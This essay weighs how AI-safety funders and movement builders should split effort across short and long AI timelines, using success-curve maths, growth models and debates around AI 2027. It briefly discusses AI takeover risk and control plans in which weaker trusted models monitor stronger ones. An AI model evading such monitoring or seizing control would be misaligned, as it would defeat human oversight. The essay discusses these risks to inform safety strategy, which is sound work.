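For people trying to improve futures without a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends preparing for AI progress to accelerate around 2045. Humanity is more likely to survive long enough for their work to matter in that case, because more people will have worked on takeover risk by then and the acceleration will probably be slower. A slower acceleration helps because many plans for controlling powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train stronger ones, and these plans are less likely to work if each generation is far more capable than the last.

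Superintelligence that arrives early could be safer in one respect, because it is more likely to come from today's methods. Today's models learn from human writing before their developers train them to behave well, which may make it easier to teach them human values than it would be with a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. MacAskill and Taylor still think that the overall risk is probably lower if AI arrives later.

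It is unclear whether people could do more to improve the future if AI timelines were longer. Researchers have studied some dangers, such as AI-enabled coups, in depth for only a few years, so another decade could reveal much better ways to prevent them. However, the AI safety community now has unusually close links with the leading AI companies. It would probably have less influence over a government project, and even less over a Chinese one.

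This uncertainty weakens the recommendation because the benefit of better odds of survival is limited. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 50% in the 2027 scenario and 80% in the 2045 one (invented figures), the same improvement to the future is worth 1.6 times as much in 2045. Even certain survival in 2045 would make it worth only twice as much. If the community's influence fell by more than half by 2045, early work would be better despite the greater danger. Influence could easily fall by that much if the leading AI project moved from a San Francisco company to a Chinese government ministry.

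Of the arguments against his focus on short timelines, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the case for improving the future. That case requires both that a large share of work should aim at better futures and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He agrees with neither claim, though he is very uncertain. The ceiling on the survival advantage supports his doubt about the second claim.

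The first doubt is about values as well as forecasts. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series, argues that improving the quality of the future matters as much as ensuring survival. Someone can accept this and still work on preventing takeover, because the two goals may differ in how many capable people already work on them and how much progress an extra person can make. A movement builder doesn't have to settle the dispute before recruiting, since recruits can change their focus later. But the dispute does affect whom to recruit, because a programme that mainly looks for machine learning engineers will produce few people who can design safeguards against a coup.

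### Students and China

Adjusting for the value of the future helps student outreach, but only moderately. In the opening example, the student programme and the briefings were equally good when the chance of early arrival was 25%. If their leverage figures measure reductions in takeover risk, and the later scenario resembles 2035, the later figures need multiplying by 1.29 on Taylor's estimates or 1.54 on MacAskill's. This raises the break-even probability to 30% or 34%. Only a funder whose probability of early arrival is between 25% and 34% has reason to switch from the briefings to the student programme. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's minimum of 50% are both outside that range.

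The case for school outreach gains less. A 16-year-old recruited in 2027 would be 24 in 2035, perhaps still studying, and 34 in 2045. Most of the programme's benefit would therefore come in a future that both authors value no more highly than the 2027 one. Having more time strengthens the case for training pupils to prevent takeover, but the higher value of the middle scenario does not. A programme for pupils who might later work on improving the future fits Forethought's advice better.

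Building an AI safety field in China is a long-timeline project for two reasons. If the field takes about ten years to develop and work starts in 2027, it will be ready slightly too late for the 2035 scenario but well before 2045. Its work is also more likely to matter on longer timelines, because Taylor's estimate of the chance of Chinese dominance rises from 10% in the first scenario to 50% in the last.

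The same fear of Chinese dominance also implies that the future such a field would protect is less valuable on average. On Forethought's model, preventing an AI takeover would preserve very little value if it left a few officials in permanent control. Taylor's figures are therefore a reason to include people in China who care about how governments use AI, as well as technical researchers. Outsiders would probably find this much harder to support, and an openly political project could endanger the technical one.

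### Seniority and political openings

Forethought's note barely covers how people's influence changes with age. Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that many people in AI safety are junior and advancing quickly in their careers, so they will hold more powerful jobs if AI arrives later. Delaney also expects some international agreements to require many steps that must be taken one after another.

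Seniority increases a person's leverage only if their influence grows faster than the total work being done on the problem. Suppose a junior official's influence grows fivefold in ten years and returns to work are logarithmic. If the total work grows by 10% a year, it will be 2.6 times as large after ten years, and an hour of the official's time will do about 1.9 times as much good as it does today. If the total grows by 25% a year, that hour will do only about half as much good as it does today.

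In *All of Benjamin_Todd's Comments + Replies*, Todd puts the possible gain higher, at about ten times as much leverage from investing in one's career, in organisations or in movement building. He thinks many people should build their leverage into the 2030s even though they might be too late. If the arrival rate is constant and there is a 50% chance of arrival within five years, a tenfold gain justifies a delay of up to 17 years. At the rate implied by Kokotajlo's minimum, it justifies a delay of only seven years. Few careers produce a tenfold gain within seven years, although some new organisations might.

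Delaney argues that the Trump administration might be unusually unlikely to listen to people calling for AI safety regulation. If so, the next administration should on average be more receptive, though it could be no better. This would give movement builders a reason to prepare for AI that arrives after January 2029, when a new president takes office, by training policy staff who will be ready by then.

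However, some political options remain under a hostile administration. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying California's state government and persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement. It recommends lobbying Congress or the administration if a much more serious AI incident occurs within six months. Someone who has given up on Washington until 2029 could therefore focus on California or the companies without assuming that AI will arrive late.

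Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger overall, and suggests aiming at roughly the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one sees a 30% chance of advanced AI arriving. That date is around 2033 when interpolated from Ord's figures, and around 2029 when interpolated from the forecast Greenblatt gave in the spring. The rule would therefore favor funding doctorates under Ord's timelines but not under Greenblatt's. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

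### If only a year remains

The November forecasts are the most immediate objection to preparing for 2035 or 2045. Jurkovic suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows it down. On that timeline, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months in a substantial share of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment in time. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on plans unlikely to produce results by then, and should probably switch to campaigning for a pause.

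On those dates, even a large advantage for later futures would make little difference. If a person can reduce takeover risk by the same amount in both scenarios, Taylor's estimates favour preparing for 2027 once it is more than about 1.3 times as likely as 2035, and MacAskill's once it is more than about 1.5 times as likely. Greenblatt's April forecast gave just under a 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, so it left a high probability for the later scenarios, much higher than Jurkovic's forecast does.

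But Jurkovic's median assumes that nobody slows AI down, and the recommended campaign aims to slow it down. If the campaign succeeded, AI would arrive later, and people now in training might finish in time to help. A year-long pause could give people in a fellowship enough time, though it would be too short for a programme for school pupils.

A pause might not bring all the benefits that MacAskill and Taylor expect from later arrival. It would give institutions time to prepare and researchers time to learn. But part of their case is that late arrival would suggest each improvement is hard to make, which would also slow the later acceleration. A pause in 2027 would not make AI harder to improve, so progress could be just as fast when companies resumed. If only American companies paused, China might also catch up in the meantime.

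In the July interview with Wiblin, Ord recommended that governments hedge against early AI while also building institutions, movements and treaties that may take many years. Jurkovic's advice conflicts with this mainly over people who could do either kind of work. An experienced lobbyist can help win a pause in 2027, and any time they spend designing a ten-year programme is taken from that campaign. Most first-year students can contribute much less to a campaign that must succeed within a year, so they give up little by continuing to train.

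## Playing to your outs and where effort can change the outcome

Some people prepare for long AI timelines because they expect short ones to end in disaster whatever anyone does. If nothing could prevent a catastrophe in 2028, work aimed at 2028 does no good, however neglected it is, and people should prepare for scenarios that humanity might survive. This argument applies "playing to your outs", a phrase from card games, to timelines. Delaney lists both this argument and an opposing one, called firefighting. If the overall risk is low, most of it probably lies in unusually early scenarios, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should work on those.

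### An idea from a losing game

A player who is losing badly at the card game Magic: The Gathering does better to work out which cards could still win the game (the outs) and plan for drawing one of them than to try to limit the damage, which almost always ends in a loss anyway. Suppose only two of the 40 cards left in the deck would save the player from losing next turn. The player has a 5% chance of drawing one and should prepare entirely for that draw, because nothing they do matters in the other 95% of cases.

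Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had just announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky argued that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had an alignment plan that could plausibly work. He thought people should still try to improve the odds of survival, and should think of each improvement as helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. The announcement appeared on April Fool's Day, but Ladish had heard Yudkowsky say almost all of it on other days.

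Ladish thought "dying with dignity" and "playing to your outs" were the same strategy with different mindsets. The first phrase made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. A good Magic player in a losing position knows that most such positions end in defeat, but keeps looking for a way to win. Ladish added that AI safety might not have any outs yet, so playing to them could mean spending most of one's time looking for them. His examples were looking for alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, and policies that would gain time.

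Delaney applies the argument in Ladish's post, which is not about timelines, to the question of when AI will arrive. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely might expect that, if humanity does survive, AI will have taken a long time to arrive. Investing in scenarios with long timelines could then do more good.

### Krueger's bet on a slower world

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had already used this reasoning to help choose a job. *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) explains why he preferred a tenure-track post at Cambridge to a position in industry. He estimated that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three in industry. If every new researcher trained others at the same rate, which few would, there would be 100 new researchers after ten years in academia and nine in industry.

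Krueger thought academia would look clearly better within five to ten years, so only someone quite confident of very short timelines should choose industry. He was also pessimistic about success on such short timelines and thought people had more leverage on longer ones. It might therefore make sense to hope that AGI was at least a decade away and plan accordingly.

In a follow-up in September 2022, Krueger criticised people for concentrating on whichever timelines seemed most likely. He wrote that humanity might be lost on short timelines, and that so many people were making this mistake that short timelines might not be especially neglected. One commenter suspected that the argument instead favoured short timelines. If the community kept growing at its current pace, the problem might receive almost 1,000 times as much total effort over 20 years as over five. Overall, the commenter guessed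 that direct work becomes ten times less valuable for every decade that AI takes to arrive, because the problem becomes 20 times less neglected but twice as tractable. Another commenter would have guessed a factor of three to five.

The figures in the reply do not fit together well, since a factor of 20 per decade comes to about 90 over 15 years, not 1,000. But even 90 is a large penalty. The commenter thought very effective field building might overcome it in some cases, because its benefits accumulate. For direct work, long timelines would be the better focus only if people knew almost exactly how much effort the problem required, or if the default chance of success was far below 1%.

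### One curve, two recommendations

Playing to your outs and firefighting both follow from the same model of how effort changes the chance of success. Yudkowsky described it in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a fictional company whose drones have poor security. One character, Amber, hopes hard work could raise the chance of securing them from 0% to 10%. Coral, a security expert, replies that effort usually multiplies the odds of success rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. Good advice might improve the odds against the company from 1,000,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1, but its chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

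Coral would see more point in helping a project that began with a 15% chance. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that chance to 47%, whereas a project that began at 95% would rise only to 99%.

If *s* is the chance of success, the odds are *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), and the natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds. Multiplying the odds by five always adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 1.6. Plotting *s* against the log-odds gives an S-shaped success curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is

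*s* × (1 − *s*)

The slope is 0.25 when success is 50% likely, 0.13 at 15%, 0.05 at 95% and 0.02 at 2%. Suppose that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds by the same small amount in every scenario. Its effect on the overall chance of success is then proportional to

*p* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

where *p* is the probability of the scenario. The table applies this to two imaginary people who agree about timelines, giving short ones 60% and long ones 40%, but disagree about the chance of success. All the figures are invented, though 60% is compatible with Kokotajlo's forecast if "short" means before 2029.

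| | Pessimist, short | Pessimist, long | Optimist, short | Optimist, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of success in it | 2% | 40% | 30% | 95% |
| Share of all successes | 7% | 93% | 32% | 68% |
| Share of all failures | 71% | 29% | 95% | 5% |
| Effect of effort | 0.012 | 0.096 | 0.126 | 0.019 |

The timelines where success is most likely are not always the ones where effort can most change the outcome. Both the pessimist and the optimist expect most successes to come on long timelines. The pessimist should work on those, because effort there does about 8 times as much good as on short ones. The optimist expects 68% of all successes to come on long timelines, but those worlds will probably be fine without extra help, so the optimist should work on short timelines, where effort does about 6.6 times as much good.

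Looking only at failures can also mislead. Delaney suggests that, if the overall risk is low, half of all catastrophes might come from the shortest fifth of timelines. That is a good reason to work on short timelines if people can prevent many of those catastrophes. The pessimist also expects most failures to come on short timelines, but can prevent hardly any of them.

Playing to your outs means ranking scenarios by their share of the successes, *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability of the scenario and *s* is the chance of success in it. Firefighting means ranking them by their share of the failures, *p* × (1 − *s*). The effect of effort depends on both *s* and 1 − *s*. The first ranking is still nearly right if success is very unlikely in every scenario, because 1 − *s* is then always close to 1, and the second is nearly right if success is very likely in every scenario. Many people's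 estimates fall between these extremes, so they need the full product, *p* × *s* × (1 − *s*).

The choice depends surprisingly little on the forecast and much more on the chances of success. With the pessimist's success rates, long timelines remain the better target until the probability of short ones exceeds 92%. With the optimist's rates, short timelines are the better target once their probability exceeds 18%, so even Erdil's 20% is just enough. If the pessimist thought success on short timelines was 20% likely instead of 2%, the two scenarios would be equally good targets. People who disagree about whether to prepare for 2028 or 2040 may therefore mainly disagree about how hard alignment is.

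Yudkowsky measures dignity in log-odds, which can confuse people choosing between scenarios. Raising the overall log-odds of survival is the same goal as raising the overall probability, because the two always rise together. But a point of log-odds gained within a nearly hopeless scenario adds far less to the overall probability than a point gained within an evenly balanced one. Someone who added up the points from each scenario would therefore overvalue work on the nearly hopeless one.

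### When a unit of effort pushes harder in one scenario

The formula assumes that effort shifts the log-odds equally in both scenarios, which Krueger's critic would deny. If neglectedness makes a unit of work shift the log-odds 20 times as much on short timelines, the pessimist's preference reverses, and short timelines are favored by about 2.5 to 1. Long timelines are then favored only if the chance of success on short ones is below about 0.8%, which is close to the critic's own exception for cases where success is far less than 1% likely. Krueger's argument therefore requires short timelines to be nearly hopeless, unless he is right that they are not especially neglected.

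The argument for abandoning short timelines also depends on the shape of the curve. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, additional work does the most good in a field that has barely begun. A very low chance of success is therefore never a reason to give up on a scenario within the plausible range of difficulty, whereas on the success curve it is. The two models behave similarly when success is moderately likely but differ when it is very unlikely, which is where the argument applies. Nobody has data on such cases, because nobody has repeatedly attempted to make superintelligence safe.

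Both models also hold the probabilities of the scenarios fixed, whereas a campaign to slow AI down tries to change them. For the pessimist, moving one percentage point of probability from short timelines to long ones raises the overall chance of success by 0.38 points. Achieving the same gain through work on short timelines would require raising the chance of success there from 2% to 2.6%. For the optimist, the same shift in probability raises the overall chance of success by 0.65 points. Two people who disagree about which scenario to work on can therefore agree that delay is valuable. These figures overstate the benefit of delay if AI that arrives late because of a pause is more dangerous than AI that arrives late because it is hard to build.

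Some of the people in these debates have since moved towards work that might change the timeline or the politics around it. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected policy and communications to be a higher priority than research. At the start of 2026, Krueger was raising money for a new nonprofit, *Evitable*, which aims to inform and organise the public and end the race to develop dangerous AI. On the podcast For Humanity that year, he estimated that less than five years remained to change course, which is too little time to count on training two generations of doctoral students.

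### Outs that nobody knows about

A Magic player can often list every card that would win the game, but people working on AI safety can't list all their outs. Commenters on Ladish's post considered this the greatest weakness of the idea of playing to your outs. One warned that a supposed out may not be real, and that the known outs may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who plays to the known outs can ruin other outs without noticing.

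Another commenter noted that one particularly awkward out is for the next few turns to be less devastating than the player expects, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any gamble. Similarly, early AI might be easier to control than the pessimist thinks. Suppose the pessimist sees a 1 in 10 chance that success on short timelines is really 30% likely, and otherwise keeps the 2% estimate. Averaging the effect of effort over both possibilities cuts the advantage of long timelines from about 8 to 1 to about 4 to 1, which still favours focusing on long timelines.

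Ladish agreed outs were hard to find and said he didn't know of any. However, he believed he knew some things outs might require, and was working on those. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people will have found outs and played to them. This is a reasonable defence of looking for outs, but it gives little support to the timeline version, which assumes people already know which worlds are winnable.

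Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that such pessimism was justified. In 2023 he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the AI safety community stopped growing and produced no highly surprising insights. He thought that AI systems at roughly human level might be easy to align, and that developers might get a long way with simple measures, such as training some AIs to argue that others are dangerous or searching intensively for inputs that make a model misbehave. Safe systems could then do large amounts of alignment research and help persuade governments to set standards. Karnofsky expected society's response to look like "a dumpster fire" but thought it might still work.

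A world in which the safety community has no time to grow is much like one with short timelines, though Karnofsky was not estimating the chance of success on short timelines specifically. If the pessimist accepts 10% for short timelines and keeps 40% for long ones, the advantage of long timelines shrinks from about 8:1 to 1.8:1. A modest bonus for neglectedness would then favour short timelines.

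One of Karnofsky's reasons for optimism is now weaker. He thought the most direct path to transformative AI looked relatively favourable because models at the time learned mostly by imitating human text, with little training that rewarded them for results. He guessed that this would get worse, and developers have since trained models much more heavily on results. His broader argument, which does not depend on this, is that a claim that success is almost impossible needs strong evidence, because so many different things would have to go wrong.

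### Bets that conflict

One commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership and expected them to do "a bunch of random stuff", often at cross-purposes. A card player makes every decision alone, but a movement contains people with different forecasts and different ideas of what could work. Suppose one group, preparing for 2040, spends years building trust with an AI company's staff, while another, preparing for 2028, organises protests outside the company's offices. Each plan could be sensible for its own timeline and still make the other less likely to succeed.

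The success curve can help people notice this problem because it lets them count harm in the scenarios they are not preparing for. On the pessimist's figures, a project for long timelines does more harm than good if it sets back work on short timelines by more than about 8 times as much as it advances work on long ones, measured in log-odds. On the optimist's figures, it does more harm than good if the setback is even a sixth as large as the gain. A group that bets on long timelines may be wrong about which figures are right, so it should be careful about harming work on short ones.

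### Convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's dialogue contains an early warning about this style of reasoning. When Amber realises that she probably can't win, she proposes to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can win only if it is. She admits that she says this whenever victory starts to look unlikely. Coral replies that a person might just possibly make such an assumption once in a lifetime, but that anyone who does it repeatedly will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

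Probabilities fall quickly as assumptions accumulate. Someone who assumes long timelines because short ones are hopeless keeps 40% of the possibilities in the example. If they also assume a receptive government and an American lead in AI, each with a 50% chance, they keep only 10%. Assuming only long timelines is much more defensible than Amber's assumption, because long timelines have a substantial probability. But it becomes less defensible each time forecasts shorten, and a planner who never revisits it could end up in Amber's position.

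Ladish distinguished between assuming something unlikely because it is comfortable, which he discouraged, and working on something that has to go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others seemed unlikely to come together in time. For example, a person could work on verifying a future treaty while expecting governments not to sign one. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to timelines, because people disagree about whether humanity needs long timelines to survive.

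A more serious worry is that desperate people will excuse harmful plans by arguing that everyone will die otherwise. Ladish answered that playing to your outs does not justify bad plans, and that most violent or crazy plans are unlikely to work anyway. One commenter was not fully reassured, because causing great damage is much easier than solving the problem. Even if the idea encouraged most readers to do useful work, a few of the others could cancel the benefit.

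Ladish accepted the concern but thought that a shortage of good plans was a bigger problem than a surplus of dangerous ones. A leading alignment researcher had recently told him that Yudkowsky's constant criticism of plans was reducing the researcher's motivation. Ladish also observed that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to execute them badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. This is only slightly reassuring, since the cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people. It is safer to count a plan's effects in every scenario, including those where the desperate assumption is false.

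### Whether movement building is a safer bet

Movement builders do not need to identify the outs in advance, because recruits can switch to another alignment scheme if one fails. Ladish gave finding talented people as one example of looking for outs. A commenter on his post was also hopeful about plans that improve the general situation, and compared them to tidying a program's code when nobody knows where the bugs are.

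The success curve shows how much this flexibility is worth. A specialised project helps in only one scenario, while a flexible one helps equally in both but pushes less hard. The pessimist should choose the flexible project only if it pushes at least 89% as hard as one designed for long timelines, and the optimist only if it pushes at least 87% as hard as one designed for short timelines. But someone who gives equal odds to the pessimist's and the optimist's success rates should choose it even if it pushes only 55% as hard. A large sacrifice for flexibility is therefore worthwhile mainly for people who don't know whether the pessimist or the optimist is right, as is probably true of most movement builders.

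However, much movement building leaves open what recruits will do but not when they can start. A school programme that comes too late for the short scenario loses 11% of its potential value on the pessimist's figures and 87% on the optimist's. Slow movement building therefore plays to the long-timeline outs, and it is a safe choice only for people who see little chance of success if timelines are short. Recruiting experienced people who can start within months is a safer bet because both their work and its timing can be adjusted.

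Public campaigning might be flexible too. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that anyone who changes strategy whenever a new model appears should look for a more robust intervention, and gives the campaign group PauseAI as an example. A campaign for a pause can keep the same demand whether AI is due in 2028 or 2040. But its methods depend on the date, because a group with ten years can recruit and train its own allies, while a group with only one needs allies who already have power.

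People who can take on many kinds of work can also do many kinds of harm. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's announcement, one reader asked how to help, and someone replied with a test, asking the reader to name five or six ways an AI safety conference could make things worse. The reader came up with several, including a speaker whose remarks on a taboo subject damage the field's reputation, and a charismatic fundraiser who diverts money to a project that speeds up unaligned AI. The person who set the test took the answers as a good sign and suggested that the reader try movement building.

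## Whether long-timeline work can wait

Movement builders who want to prepare for both short and long timelines could do the short-timeline work first. That work has to happen now if timelines are short, and there will be time for slower work afterwards if they are long. One reader of Delaney's post on which timelines to act on recommended this order for that reason.

Delaney lists a version of this argument under "option value", the benefit of keeping choices open. Someone who wrongly prepares for 2028 can make a new plan in 2029, but someone who wrongly prepares for 2040 will have no time to make a new one. The argument assumes that delaying long-timeline work does little harm, that people will realize early enough that timelines are long, and that they can then switch.

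### The cost of a late start

Some work can wait without loss, and research that needs a lot of programming may even benefit from waiting. One AI safety researcher compared it to interstellar travel, where a probe launched in 2040 could overtake one launched in 2025 because it would have better engines. If AI tools halve programming time every year, a project that waits two years needs only a quarter as much. The researcher judged that half of their own papers from 2024 had been mistimed. But writing them had made the researcher better at research, and that experience takes time to gain.

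Movement building is hard to postpone because growth compounds and some work has to be done in sequence. Ord described both effects in the 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. If a movement grows by 20% a year, starting three years late makes it smaller by a factor of 1.2³, or about 1.7, at any later date. It can catch up only by growing faster. If the world needs the movement in ten years, the movement must grow by 30% a year for the remaining seven. If the world needs it in five years, it must grow by 58% a year for two, and few students can finish their training in that time, however much money a funder adds.

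The penalty for starting late shrinks as growth levels off. A movement might start at 1% of its maximum size, grow by about 20% a year at first, and slow as it runs out of people to recruit. A three-year delay would leave it 1.7 times smaller ten years after the original starting date and 1.4 times smaller after 25 years. After 40 years the delay would hardly matter. A late start therefore does little harm if AI arrives in the 2060s, but much more if it arrives in 2036.

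The funder from the opening example shows how much this matters. Suppose the funder can now afford both grants, but must make one today and the other in three years. If AI arrives before 2029, the second grant is worthless. If it arrives later, the briefings are worth as much in three years as they are today, while the student programme loses value in proportion to the movement's lost growth. With the original leverage figures and a probability *p* of early arrival, the two orders are worth

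- briefings first: 10*p* + (3 + 6 ÷ 1.73) × (1 − *p*)
- students first: 1*p* + (6 + 3) × (1 − *p*)

They are equal when *p* is 22%. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates.

| Annual growth | How many times smaller after a three-year delay | Fund the briefings first if early arrival is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 14% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 22% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 25% |
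| 54%, the field's rate from 2017 to 2025 | 3.7 | 33% |

The deferral argument would be right to put the briefings first, however unlikely early AI was, if the student programme lost nothing by waiting. At 20% growth, being able to make both grants rather than one lowers the break-even probability only from 25% to 22%. Erdil's 20% is below that, so the funder should still start with the students. On Kokotajlo's minimum of 50%, the briefings come first at every growth rate in the table, because the loss from starting the student programme late is limited, whereas a missed chance to influence the early scenario can't be recovered.

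### Noticing that timelines are long

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns that the uncertainty about timelines will very probably last until events are upon us, when only "knee-jerk responses" will be possible. He was addressing governments that want proof that AI is near before they act. A movement builder who defers slow work is instead waiting for evidence that AI is far away. If it is far away, some of that evidence is bound to come, because time will rule out the shorter timelines. Reaching the end of 2029 without transformative AI, for example, would rule out its arrival by then.

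But that would not show whether AI was due in 2031 or 2045. The same person could still see a substantial chance of transformative AI in the next three years and postpone the slow work again. Someone who applied the deferral argument every three years would not start a student programme until they had positive evidence that AI was a long way off.

Such evidence might appear in the 2030s. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said that growth in computing power and the research workforce should slow a lot during that decade. If AGI has not arrived by then, it becomes less likely to arrive in each later year. But a movement that waits until late 2033 to start will lose seven years of growth, which at 20% a year will leave it 3.6 times smaller. In the funder's example, waiting that long raises the break-even probability from 22% to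 32%.

Forecasts could give earlier notice, but the recent record is discouraging. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI fell from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2030 by January 2026. The next month, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that progress on the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. These gave movement builders two good signs of longer timelines, both from people known for expecting AI early.

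The signs did not last, and by April AI Futures Project was shortening its forecasts again. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Anyone who had moved from urgent to slow work in February would have had strong reasons to move back in November, and would have achieved little in either.

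People will also notice at different times. Mowshowitz found many sceptics even after METR's assessment, so a movement whose members each wait to be convinced would switch gradually. One partial remedy, suggested in an online discussion of career plans, is to choose a strategy and set a date in advance for reconsidering it. This prevents endless postponement and discourages people from changing plans after every forecast, though it doesn't recover the lost growth.

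### What carries over from one timeline to the other

A person who prepares for the wrong timeline loses less if the work is still useful on the actual one. Greenblatt expects most work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to longer ones without doing much harm there, as long as the people doing it consider the possible harm. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones in practice.

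One critic of Ord's essay offered some support for the second claim. Many people study problems other than alignment on the assumption that there will be time to use the results, but the critic had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if timelines were short. The best answer the critic knew of was to pause AI.

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, is more hopeful that long-timeline work could help even if timelines are short, because future AI systems could continue research that humans have no time to finish. A commenter agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make this kind of work about ten times less useful. Such research also takes time away from policy work and testing existing models. Movement building benefits even less from AI systems continuing the work,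 because a half-trained student, unlike an unfinished proof, is of little use to them.

Work aimed at short timelines helps more in long timelines than the reverse, because it leaves trained people behind and can attract new ones. If everyone in AI safety left to do doctorates, one person pointed out, the field would publish less in the meantime and machine learning researchers would have less to engage with. Even so, Forethought denies that all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred". A fellowship that trains alignment researchers for 2028 may supply good mentors for 2038, but it does not supply the recruits a student programme would have found in the meantime.

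Urgency could also reduce later capacity by driving people out of long training or exhausting them. There are few documented cases, and none measures the overall loss. One member of the effective altruism community reports seeing people abandon projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. Levin left a master's degree unfinished, but that is hard to call a loss because Levin's own calculation favours going straight to work.

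Recruitment may have narrowed too. Todd thinks general effective altruism movement building became less attractive than direct work on AI after timelines shortened between 2022 and 2024. If many people followed this reasoning, the field may now have more researchers and fewer newcomers. Even if that was the right decision given the forecasts at the time, it could leave a shortage of experienced people in 2035. Nobody seems to have counted how many people gave up long training or burned out because they believed timelines were short, although fellowships could easily ask about this in the surveys they already run.

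### When a named year passes

People who defer long-timeline work also need the public to listen to them later. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on early AI became too large and conveyed confidence that AI was coming soon, it could look silly when AI didn't arrive on schedule. It would then be harder to get attention for late AI, which he considered more likely. He thought the field should be able to guard against this.

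Ord is more worried. In his experience, academics who name a year hope that people will take it as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because so many people have heard of *AI 2027* and so many journalists reported it as a sharp prediction. He thinks that if AI arrives in 2035, people working on its risks may have lost much of their influence by then. He therefore advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them if timelines turn out to be long.

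The standard reply is that forecasters can give AGI some chance of arriving by a certain date without expecting it by then. When AXRP interviewed Lifland, he thought Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%. That forecast leaves an 80% chance that 2027 will end without AGI, so such an outcome would hardly count against it. Similarly, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* was published, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which announced the scenario. *AI 2027* kept the earlier year because it was still his single most likely one and changing the story would have been annoying.

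The reply is correct, but it did not persuade the press. In January 2026 AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its authors were once confident of 2027. Several articles also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, which made the revision look larger than it was. The *Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". The 2027 date therefore drew bad press for the project almost two years before it could prove wrong.

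Readers of Ord's essay argued about the title in 2026. One asked why the scenario was not set in 2029 or 2030, given that the authors' medians were later than 2027, and feared that the public would dismiss them as "tech-bro idiots" once the year passed. One of the scenario's authors answered that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was fine if the team was open about it. Another participant thought prudence could equally favour an early date, since people should hear about a serious risk even if it is less than 50% likely to occur that soon.

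A harsher exchange took place in the comments on Yudkowsky's (2025) *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky said the title "AI 2027" had sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect it to have any effect, though a member of the team thought they would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Kokotajlo checked the team's survey of possible titles and concluded that, of his own top three, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Another commenter thought the timelines were too aggressive but wasn't worried about the name. They argued that nobody will mind it if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped otherwise.

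The name probably also brought benefits. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario received more attention than he had expected, most of it positive, and that it led many people to take early AI more seriously. He thought those now entering AI safety because of it probably understood the threat better than people who came by other routes. He also conceded that the name had made readers focus on dates more than the team anticipated. A movement builder has to weigh these recruits against any who are put off in 2028.

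Suppose, in the funder's example, that funding urgent work first means campaigning on an early date. If that date passes, the later student programme is worth a fifth less because fewer people trust its organisers. The break-even probability then rises from 22% to 26%. The figure of a fifth is invented, but the example shows that a moderate loss of trust would matter less than waiting until 2033 to switch.

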